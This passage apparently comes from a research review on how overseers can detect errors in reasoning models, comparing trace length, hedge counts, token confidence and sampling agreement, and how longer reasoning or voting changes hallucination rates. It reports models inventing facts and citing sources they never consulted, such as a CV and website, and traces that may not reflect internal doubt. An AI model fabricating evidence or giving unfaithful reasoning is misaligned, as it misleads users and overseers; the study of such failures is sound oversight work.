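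Average token confidence over a whole trace behaves very differently from an extreme value, such as the trace's lowest confidence. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a popular score that averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. On 500 mathematics problems, with 16 traces each from a small reasoning model, length alone ranked traces at least as well as this score. Once the analysis accounted for length, the score contained no information about correctness.

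A longer trace has more windows, so its minimum confidence tends to be lower by chance, even if nothing else differs. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the minimum of 10 lies on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the minimum of 100 lies 2.5 below. Braun and colleagues tested a related score that averages confidence over the whole output, and its AUROC fell by less than two points when they compared outputs of similar length. The two results are compatible, and they favour averages over minimums.

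### Can the beginning of a trace predict an error?

An early warning would make it unnecessary to generate the rest of the trace. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) computed entropy and four similar measures over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens and trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers. They propose two kinds of failure. In a *committed failure*, the model settles on a wrong path early, and an early window predicts the error better than the full trace. In *persistent uncertainty*, the uncertainty builds throughout, and the full trace predicts the error best. They classified 14 of 23 combinations of models and questions as committed failure and 9 as persistent uncertainty.

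If this distinction holds, it could help an overseer predict when extra samples are likely to repeat an error and when they would expose it. The statistical support for it is weaker than it looks. The paper reports that the early window won in all 14 committed cases, but a case only counts as committed if an early window won, so this result was certain in advance. The early window's average advantage was also tiny, at 0.013 on PR-AUC, a measure of error detection on which 1 is perfect and guessing scores the error rate. The experiment does show that later tokens often add little, since an early window did about as well as a full trace in many cases.

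Neither token probabilities nor the reasoning itself showed uncertainty very well after long reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, token measures from a single run scored a PR-AUC of about 0.42, while agreement among 15 runs scored about 0.78. Adding the token measures to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045 in three models, but each gain was within the margin of error.

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, looked at both the level of uncertainty and how it changed over a reasoning trace. They described each trace with 30 numbers, such as the average uncertainty in its early, middle and late parts and the slope from start to finish. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in traces that ended in a right answer. A classifier trained on these numbers predicted whether answers to the grade-school problems in GSM8K were correct, with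 an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 across five small models. The best AUROC from the first 300 tokens alone was 0.801.

On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, the same method had an AUROC of 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.52 to 0.67 for the other four models. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model and question set, so these results apply to an overseer who already has graded answers from the same model on the same kind of task.

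### Do learned scores transfer?

Althoubi trained a classifier on six signals using MATH-500 and compared it with plain agreement among samples. The classifier gained about 0.012 AUROC when the test included MATH-500, but nothing on the four question sets it had not seen. Classifiers moved between model families usually kept their ranking but not their scale. One fitted on Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3 itself.

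*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer. Its method splits a trace into separate claims, estimates confidence in the conclusion from the model's internal states, and then adjusts that estimate according to how well the earlier claims support the conclusion. The method was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and tested on that set and three others. On average, its AUROC was a relative 3.1% higher than that of the best earlier methods, and ECE fell by up to 45%. A second, larger language model judges whether the claims support each other, so part of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from uncertainty in the model that wrote the trace.

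Scores that need no training also have a transfer problem, because someone still has to choose a threshold. Singal set thresholds on the questions about objects in photographs, to withhold the 20% of answers with the highest entropy or the longest traces, and applied them unchanged to a harder set of visual puzzles. The entropy threshold let through 45.5% of the answers, of which 91.0% were correct. Traces were generally longer on the harder questions, so the length threshold let through only 23.2%, of which 88.7% were correct.

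### Trace length as a sign of doubt

Despite these problems, length is easy to measure, because anyone who can see the trace can count its tokens. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested it on reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5, using ten question sets and three ways of asking for confidence. Shorter traces were more likely to end in right answers. On average, the AUROC for length was within two or three points of the AUROC for the model's stated confidence. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC for length ranged from 0.62 on the hard questions of SuperGPQA to 0.81 on TriviaQA.

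The two signals overlap only partly, so Devic and colleagues put them on a common scale and added them. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $\ell$ the length of the trace, the combined score is

$$s = \frac{c - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c} - \frac{\ell - \bar{\ell}}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where the bars are averages over the question set and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. This beat both signals alone in 110 of 120 comparisons on the 32B models. It requires no graded answers, although it does require a batch of questions from which to compute the averages.

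Devic and colleagues found that longer reasoning predicted errors even among questions of the same difficulty, using 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had sorted by level. This suggests that the link isn't only due to hard questions taking longer and being easier to get wrong. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controls for difficulty more strictly by comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem. For two small reasoning models, the traces behind wrong answers were on average about 5,500 and 5,900 tokens longer.

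Averages like these can exaggerate the difference. In one of the models that Devic and colleagues trained, traces averaged 2,846 characters for wrong answers and 795 for right answers, but the medians were 836 and 631. The typical trace was therefore only about a third longer for a wrong answer, and most of the gap in the averages came from a minority of very long traces.

Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful signal only through reasoning training. Althoubi disagrees, having found that output length on MATH-500 had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 in all eight configurations, with or without reasoning. The highest value belonged to Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the difference to the questions. An ordinary model's answers vary greatly in length on open mathematics problems but are all short on multiple-choice questions. Length had an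 AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open mathematics but 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple choice. Reasoning training may make length informative on questions where an ordinary model would have written very little.

Length also transferred worse than other signals. Moving from MATH-500 to the other sets lowered its AUROC by 0.08 to 0.22 in every configuration. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice sets explain some of this drop, but they also affect agreement, whose AUROC usually fell less.

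On some tasks the relationship may reverse, with longer traces scoring higher. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), models had to extract causes and effects from documents. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its reasoning traces and 0.58 on the longest, on a scale that combines how many relationships it found with how many of those were correct. The correlation between trace length and score was weak in all the models. In extraction, unlike in answering a single question, a longer trace may simply mean that the model worked through more of the document.

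All of this evidence is correlational. Doubt can lengthen a trace, but length alone need not indicate doubt. Braun and colleagues devised a test that keeps the question and answer fixed and pads the reasoning with irrelevant filler. The filler adds no evidence about the answer, so any change in a score is a response to length or to the disruption. A raw token count fails this test because the padding always raises it. Anything else that lengthens traces for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as a higher effort setting or a new version of the model, could mislead an overseer in the same way, so a limit on length would need resetting after each such change.

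### Are hedges anything more than length?

Long traces contain more words of every kind, including "maybe" and "wait". Devic and colleagues found that such words tend to be *forking tokens*, which appear where the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and the text could have gone in a different direction. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting how often the 50 highest-entropy tokens appeared predicted errors about as well as trace length did, with an average AUROC of 0.738 compared with 0.728 for length. Counting a single word, usually "maybe", reached 0.724, though the researchers used the graded answers to choose the best word for each question set.

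Althoubi tested how much of this signal remains after accounting for output length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.807. This fell to 0.474, slightly below chance, after a statistical correction for length, and to 0.611 when the number of hedges was divided by length. The two results differ because division assumes that hedges grow in exact proportion to length, which may not be true. Under either correction, length accounted for most of the signal in the hedge count.

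A smaller difference in hedging between right and wrong attempts may remain after controlling for length, the model and the individual problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) applied these controls and found that wrong attempts at H-ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. On a second set of problems, the estimated difference was larger but so imprecise that it could have been zero. Even if the average difference is real, it may be too small to identify individual errors.

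Counting hedges also doesn't show whether the model resolved its doubt. If a model writes "maybe it was Pericles" and then rules him out on good grounds, there is less reason to doubt its answer than if it moves on without checking. *SELFDOUBT* therefore proposes a ratio that compares the hedging in a trace with the explicit self-checking. The ratio needs only the text, so it could work where a provider shows the trace but not the token probabilities.

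### Do doubts in the trace reach the answer?

Doubts in a reasoning trace affect the confidence a model states when asked. When Yoon and colleagues removed the hedges from finished traces, the model stated higher confidence. But stated confidence doesn't reflect all the evidence of error in the trace. Devic and colleagues found that among answers for which OpenThinker2 stated the same confidence, those with longer traces were more often wrong.

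If a model isn't asked for its confidence and can answer only with a letter or a number, it may have no way to express doubt. Very strong doubt can still show up as a failure to answer. In Singal's experiment, Qwen's reasoning model left 22% of the questions about photographs without a usable yes or no, mostly after traces that never reached a conclusion. Those traces averaged 124 tokens, compared with 60 for a correct "yes" and 74 for a false one. The false "yes" answers are more troubling, because the model reasoned for slightly longer than it did before a correct "yes" but gave an answer that looked the same.

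It is harder to tell whether the doubts in a trace are the ones that affect the answer. Thoria and colleagues cite Boppana and colleagues (2026), who trained probes on the internal activations of reasoning models and could identify the final answer well before it appeared in the text. If the answer is already settled internally, a later "wait, let me check" may be a habit from training rather than a sign that the model could still change its answer. Thoria and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Young on open-weight reasoning models, which reports that what the models write while thinking can differ from what they put in their answers. Traces can still be useful evidence, since a habit can still be more common before errors, but an overseer can't assume that the words of a trace accurately record the model's doubt.

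How faithfully a trace appears to express a model's doubt depends on which independent estimate of that doubt is used for comparison. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the confidence expressed in traces from two models with three estimates. The choice of estimate made more difference than the length of the trace. The traces typically matched agreement among samples less well than they matched the other two estimates, one of which uses token probabilities. This fits the Henry example, where a trace heading for 40 can faithfully express how sure the model is along that path and still contain no sign that most other traces would have ended at 25.

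Braun and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's internal doubt can affect what it writes. When they added one of their doubt directions to the model's internal state while it was reading a prompt or reasoning, the model began to hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. Because this doubt was artificially induced, the experiment doesn't show how often naturally arising doubt is missing from the text.

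## Which approach leads to fewer invented facts?

A model that cannot recall a fact can decline to answer, or it can produce something plausible. Researchers call a plausible invention a hallucination. On short factual questions every reply is right, wrong or a refusal, so the *hallucination rate*, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, is a product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{attempt})$$

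A model can invent fewer facts by knowing more or by answering fewer questions. When it has to rely on memory, extra computation mostly changes how many questions it tries to answer. Longer reasoning often increases that number, while voting among sampled answers reduces it.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested both approaches without letting the models search. It used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions resemble search queries ("highest hockey stadium in india"), while the FRAMES questions require combining several facts ("What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"). The standard prompt told the model to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Another language model graded the replies and disagreed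 with human graders on only 2 of 300.

### Longer reasoning and the willingness to answer

The researchers made 14 models reason longer by raising the effort setting, raising the token budget, or inserting "Wait" up to 12 times, depending on the model. Accuracy mostly stayed the same. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort and got almost the same number of questions right. The clearest gains came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, whose smallest budget of 256 tokens often cut them off before they finished.

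Hallucinations often increased with higher reasoning effort. On SimpleQA, the rate rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b (an open-weight OpenAI model), 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at high effort but not at low effort. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer 95% of these questions at low effort.

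That 95% is high partly because a new error can replace only a refusal or a right answer, and a small model has few right answers on SimpleQA to lose. But the overall numbers support the same explanation, because if wrong answers rise by 25 points while right answers barely change, refusals must have fallen by about 25 points.

Two models hallucinated less when they reasoned for longer. Grok-3 mini's hallucination rate fell by 4.4 percentage points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell by 12 points on SimpleQA and about 8 on the other two, though it still hallucinated more than comparable open models. Of the SimpleQA errors that disappeared, 93% for Grok-3 mini and 89% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B became "I don't know" answers, and neither model recalled more facts. Longer reasoning can make a model either more or less likely to answer.

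The prompt also affects the hallucination rate. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers gave them prompts that did not mention declining. GPT-5 mini's 15-point rise is therefore not strictly comparable with the other models' changes. Claude's prompt also told it to use all its thinking tokens. When the researchers removed the invitation to decline for some of the other models, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from 30% to more than 90%. Few of the changes in reasoning length had nearly as large an effect.

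### Some reasoning against none

Turning reasoning on, as opposed to making it longer, often helped. The table shows SimpleQA results in percent, first with reasoning off or at a minimal setting, then with a small amount of reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Attempted | Wrong among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 44.6 → 56.3 | 55 → 26 |
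| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 97.4 → 62.7 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 41.7 → 70.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 60.5 → 72.2 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 80.9 → 33.3 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 52.6 → 36.5 | 92 → 91 |

Only the two GPT-5 models became much more accurate on the questions they attempted. GPT-5 answered more questions and made fewer errors. Gemini attempted many more questions at about the same accuracy as before, so both its right and wrong answers increased. Qwen3-8B didn't learn to answer anything new, but it cut its hallucination rate by 47 points by declining two thirds of the questions instead of one fifth.

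Together, this table and the earlier result show that GPT-5's hallucination rate fell from about 25% with minimal reasoning to 15% at low effort, then rose to roughly 24% at high effort. At high effort, however, it also gave about twice as many right answers as it did without reasoning. GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 82% to 41%, then rose to about 56%. Apparently, a short reasoning trace is enough for these models to retrieve what they have learned and detect what is missing, while a much longer one allows them to build a case for an unsupported answer.

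### What a vote does with "I don't know"

Zhao and colleagues also had five of the models answer each question in SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric up to 15 times and took the most common reply. Accuracy again changed little. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 4 points on SimpleQA. But hallucinations fell in all five models, by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

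When sampled answers are put to a vote, "I don't know" has an advantage over guesses because all refusals count as the same answer, whereas guesses may differ from sample to sample. Suppose a model asked for the year of an award declines in 40% of samples and gives each of twenty wrong years in 3%. A single sample is wrong 60% of the time, but "I don't know" wins a vote of 15 samples about 95% of the time.

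If most samples give the same wrong year, voting makes the error more likely. Hallucinations fell overall, so such questions must have been less common than those where the guesses varied.

Most of the errors that voting removed became refusals. When a model answered a SimpleQA question wrongly with one sample but not with a vote over 15, the vote produced "I don't know" 74% of the time for GPT-5 mini, 80% for o3-mini and 97% for Qwen3-8B. By contrast, two thirds of the errors that voting removed for Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric became right answers, possibly because Google's models contain more facts about the sort of thing people search for.

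For GPT-5 mini, the two approaches used similar numbers of tokens. It wrote about 300 reasoning tokens per question at low effort, so 15 samples come to about 4,400, while one run at high effort used about 3,300. The 15 samples lowered its hallucination rate by 8 points, and the single long run raised it by 15. An overseer mainly concerned with invented facts would prefer the samples, provided that more refusals are acceptable.

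The advantage depends on the model declining to answer at least some of the time. If every sample contains a guess, a plain vote must return a guess. Preventing that would require a rule that withholds the answer when the votes are too scattered.

### Why neither approach can supply a missing fact

Accuracy hardly changed under either approach, and Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. They consider *arbitrary facts*, whose answers can't be predicted from anything else, such as an obscure person's birthday. Let $A$ be the true answer, drawn uniformly from $m$ candidates, and let $\hat{p}$ be the trained model. Let $T$ be everything the model produces while working on the question, including any token probabilities, whether in one long trace, a hundred short samples or a mixture. Let $\hat{R}$ be the reply computed from $T$.

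The true answer can affect the reply only by way of what the model learned in training:

$$A \to \hat{p} \to T \to \hat{R}$$

In a chain like this, each step can lose information about $A$ but cannot add any. This is the *data processing inequality*. In terms of mutual information,

$$I(A; \hat{R}) \le I(A; T) \le I(A; \hat{p})$$

The next step turns this limit on information into a limit on accuracy. Let $P_e$ be the probability that the reply is not the true answer, with refusals counted as errors. Someone who has seen the reply and still wants to know $A$ has two things left to find out. One is whether the reply is right, which is a yes-or-no question and so involves at most $\ln 2$ nats of uncertainty. The other arises only if the reply is not right, and is which candidate is the true one, worth at most $\ln m$ nats. Therefore

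$$H(A \mid \hat{R}) \le \ln 2 + P_e \ln m$$

Before the reply, the uncertainty about $A$ was $\ln m$, so the reply has provided $I(A; \hat{R}) = \ln m - H(A \mid \hat{R})$. Substituting and rearranging gives a form of *Fano's inequality*:

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I(A; \hat{p}) + \ln 2}{\ln m}$$

For a birthday that the model never encountered, $I(A; \hat{p}) = 0$ and $m = 365$, so

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{0.693}{5.900} \approx 0.88$$

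If a model has no information about a birthday, the formula shows that no amount of sampling or reasoning can bring its error below about 88%. The true minimum is 99.7%, because such a model can't do better than one correct guess in 365. The formula is loose here because it allows the full $\ln 2$ for uncertainty about whether the guess is right, when the guess is almost always wrong. It is more useful when the model has partial knowledge. For example, to get about half of such birthdays right, a model must already hold at least 2.26 nats of information about each one, or 38% of what it would need to know the date for certain.

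Few real questions fit this case exactly. If some answers are much more likely than others, a model can do well by guessing the most likely one, so the bound is weaker. Many questions need some reasoning as well as recall, and the bound does not limit gains on the reasoning part.

It also leaves open whether the model invents anything. Every attempted answer is right or wrong, so the bound on accuracy implies

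$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge P(\text{attempt}) - \frac{I(A; \hat{p}) + \ln 2}{\ln m}$$

For the unknown birthday, the last term is about 0.12. A model that always answers such questions must therefore hallucinate on at least 88% of them. A model that answers a fifth of them must hallucinate on at least 8% of all the questions, and one that never answers hallucinates on none.

The bound limits how accurately a model can state a birthday, but not how well its ignorance of the birthday can be detected. A model that never learned the date might give ten different dates in ten samples. None of those dates contains any information about the right one, but their disagreement is good evidence that the model is guessing. So the bound puts the same ceiling on the accuracy of both approaches, and experiments are needed to show which better detects ignorance.

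### When there is something to find

Longer reasoning can reduce invented facts when the model has a search tool, because it can get information about the answer from outside. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for obscure facts that meet several conditions at once. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by more than 10 percentage points.

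The drop with search came from greater accuracy on the questions GPT-5 mini attempted. With more reasoning, the share of its attempts that were wrong fell from 29% to 13%, and the share of questions it left unanswered fell slightly, from 42% to 39%. In the experiments from memory, most reductions in hallucination had come from declining to answer.

Even without search, reasoning can help if the model knows the necessary facts but has to combine them. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5's accuracy on FRAMES from 14.6% to 64.9%. One FRAMES question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a reasoning budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only as far as the new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. When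 the researchers doubled its budget in this way, 71.5% of the hallucinations that disappeared on FRAMES became right answers.

### How an early guess gathers support

The reasoning traces of gpt-oss-20b give some idea of how a model goes from declining a question to answering it wrongly. One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain and answered that it didn't know. At high effort, it started just as uncertainly, with 2008 and 2004, and then suggested "maybe in 2005". It went on to cite a memory of reading that date, an entry on his CV and a list on the association's website, though it had no access to the CV or the website. After going over these supposed sources several times, it wrote that it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005.

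The right answer is 1993. The model's reasoning also included an invented claim that the association named its first fellows in 2001, which would have ruled out 1993.

A false premise can also lead a model to reject correct information. When asked about the villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer, gpt-oss-20b dated *Wonderlands* to 2024 instead of 2022. This led it to a game from 2014 and an invented villain. Late in its reasoning trace, it mentioned *Borderlands 2*, from 2012, and even the correct release year, but rejected both because they did not fit the dates it had already settled on. At low reasoning effort, it made the same dating error, but its reasoning became confused and it declined to answer.

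Something similar happened when Gemini 2.5 Flash had to recall the bond amount in a 2006 court case, which was $3,000. With a budget of 256 tokens, it ran out and declined to answer. With 512, a summary of its reasoning included a finding that several news organizations agreed on $2 million, although the model could not consult any of them.

Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They chose the examples to illustrate it, so they also checked more broadly where gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answers first appeared in the reasoning trace. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. It was also repeated more often in the longer traces.

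These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The model's traces were over eight times as long at high effort, so 17% of a high-effort trace is about three times as many tokens as 46% of a shorter one. The wrong answer therefore probably appeared later in absolute terms, and the percentage fell because much more text followed it. The researchers also do not report the same figures for right answers. A model that correctly recalls a date early on may also repeat it many times while checking, so repetition alone does not distinguish false confidence from justified confidence.

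Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied the build-up of errors on a larger scale, though in long written answers rather than reasoning traces. Chakrabarti split each answer into separate claims and checked them. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and for the 8-billion-parameter model it was 1.71 times as likely. An obscure topic could produce runs of errors without one causing another, so Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained. That controls for differences between topics, but a difficult stretch within a single answer could still produce a run of errors.

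The abstract's claim that "bigger language models are less reliable" is inconsistent with the paper's results. After a true claim, the chance of a false one fell from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the 8B model. After a false claim, it fell from about 0.80 to 0.50, calculated using the factors above. The larger model makes fewer errors in both cases, but its errors are more concentrated, so a first false claim is a stronger reason to distrust the next sentence.

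Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. Where a model's predictions disagreed sharply with a stronger model's, the method suppressed the candidate tokens with the most unusual disagreement, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This cut the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. Chakrabarti takes this as proof that the disagreement causes later errors. But the method uses the stronger model's probability for every candidate token, which is outside information, just as search results are. Some of the improvement may come from that information.

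Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims as first ones. Once a model has written a false statement, the text that follows may be quite predictable from it. The comparison covers only false claims, though. If entropy also falls for true claims later in an answer, it could still rank true claims above false ones as well as before.

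Independent samples offer some protection because each starts again from the question. A second run of gpt-oss-20b would not have "maybe in 2005" in its context and might well settle on 2008. A longer trace keeps every earlier guess in context. The model can still withdraw a guess, as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did with Pericles, but it has to do so despite any support for the guess it has written since.

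### Guessing in the models of late 2026

The models in these experiments are mostly from 2025. For newer models, the best evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rates in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort.

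These rates do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of its facts wrong. Artificial Analysis leaves right answers out of the calculation:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}$$

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, among the questions it doesn't get right. If a model gets two thirds of the questions right, a rate of 59% means that about 20% of all its replies are wrong. The rate can rise even if the number of wrong answers stays the same. A model with 40 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 40 refusals has a rate of 33%. If it later gets 30 of the refused questions right and nothing else changes, its rate rises to 67%.

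The company also publishes a net score, which amounts to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which implies that it answered 22% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a rate of 11%, which imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Carbon gave fewer right answers than Fable but had a higher net score because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer.

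A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In a September 2026 version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model running without reasoning, which presumably declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know. The rate also depends heavily on how hallucination is defined and which questions are asked. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra put the model's hallucination rate at 4.2% and then at 2%. Its rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%.

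Hallucination rates can differ greatly between models at the same effort setting. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's was 92%, while Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Long reasoning evidently doesn't force a model to guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task across the company's whole set of tests and GPT-6 Astra 27,000, yet Argon has by far the lower hallucination rate. How developers train a model to respond when it doesn't know the answer, including whether they reward lucky guesses, probably matters more than how long it reasons.

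Isolating the effect of reasoning requires comparing the same model at several effort levels. The available comparisons fit the pattern Zhao and colleagues found for accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly at maximum effort and 67% one level lower. In an April 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 at 57% on its "xhigh" setting and 56% on "high". GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh, so it did not benefit overall from extra reasoning on factual questions.

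These comparisons are between neighbouring settings near the top of the range, where other abilities may not improve much either. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on the overall index, which combines nine tests, as 43 at low effort and 55 at both high and xhigh. Comparing low effort with high effort would better test whether longer reasoning still makes the newest models guess more. Accuracy and net score also don't fully determine how often a model declines, because both are rounded, which could hide a one-point difference.

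## At equal cost, which approach better separates right answers from wrong ones?

The best signal for ranking right answers above wrong ones with a given number of tokens depends on how long each run reasons. At about 200 tokens per question, agreement among ten quick answers ranks them better than the confidence a model states after brief reasoning. When every run reasons at length, the confidence stated in one run usually ranks them better than agreement between two runs, and combining the two signals works better still. With GPT-5 mini, 15 short runs used about as many tokens as one long run and invented fewer facts, but an overseer can't tell from a lower error rate which of the remaining answers are wrong.

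### What has to be equal

Equal cost can mean an equal number of runs, of tokens or of dollars. A signal that uses $K$ runs costs roughly

$$\text{cost} = K\,(c_{\text{in}}\,n + c_{\text{out}}\,L) + G$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens each run reads, $L$ is the number it writes (including its reasoning trace), and $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. $G$ is the cost of any extra work, such as running a second model to group answers by meaning. If a comparison equalizes only $K$, a run of 200 tokens counts the same as one of 20,000. Equalizing only written tokens leaves out $G$ and the cost of the tokens the model reads.

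Comparing the two approaches at the same number of tokens can still be unfair if runs are cut off before they finish. If a problem takes 10,000 tokens to solve, 12,000 tokens allow one complete solution or three unfinished attempts of 4,000 tokens each. Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison, because AUROC measures only how well a method's confidence scores separate its own right answers from its wrong ones. A method that gets many hard questions wrong, but gives those answers low confidence, can have a higher AUROC than a method that gets most of them right.

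### Ten quick answers against one reasoned answer

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, compared the two approaches by matching the number of tokens each generated. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the distilled DeepSeek model that Yoon and colleagues also tested, on 270 open-ended questions. About half were factual questions and half were mathematics problems from GSM8K and AIME.

For parallel sampling, the model answered ten times at a temperature of 1.0 without reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grouped the answers by meaning. The final answer came from the largest group, and semantic entropy measured the model's uncertainty. For the reasoning approach, the model reasoned for 200 tokens and then gave one answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. The researchers fixed the length by cutting off longer traces and adding "Wait" to shorter ones.

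| Questions | Signal | Tokens written | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| All 270 | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| All 270 | Semantic entropy of ten answers | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |
| Facts | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts | Semantic entropy of ten answers | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
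| Mathematics | Stated confidence after reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy of ten answers | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, the difference in AUROC is barely larger than the margins of error. The difference is clear on mathematics, but 200 tokens is too few to work through a competition problem, so the model often had to state its confidence before finishing the calculation. With traces of about 3,500 tokens, some 15 times as many as the ten quick answers combined, its stated confidence nearly matched semantic entropy.

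Podolak and Verma conclude that semantic entropy looks better only because it uses a larger budget. Their results support this for facts but not for mathematics, where semantic entropy still beat stated confidence by 0.13 in AUROC at about the same number of tokens. Over all 270 questions the lead was 0.16, larger than in either group alone. The overall AUROC also compares right answers in one subject with wrong answers in the other, and stated confidence must have done worse on those pairs. Evidently, a stated confidence of 90% implied a different chance of being right in mathematics than on factual questions.

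Whether the better ranking makes up for the lower accuracy depends on how many answers the user needs. The following estimates assume that, for each method, the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, which is only a rough approximation. Out of 100 questions, getting 15 right answers would mean accepting about 2 wrong ones with semantic entropy and 3 with stated confidence. Getting 30 right answers would mean accepting about 14 wrong ones with semantic entropy but only 11 with stated confidence. Getting 40 would be impossible with the ten quick samples, because their vote was right on only 37 questions. So the ten quick answers suit a user who needs a few very safe answers, and the single reasoned answer suits one who needs many.

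The token counts leave out the tokens GPT-4o-mini used to group the answers, so the sampling approach used somewhat more compute than the table shows. The experiment also covers only one model, and all the sampled answers were generated without reasoning, so it doesn't show how ten reasoned answers would compare with one trace ten times as long.

### Does stated confidence just summarize the trace?

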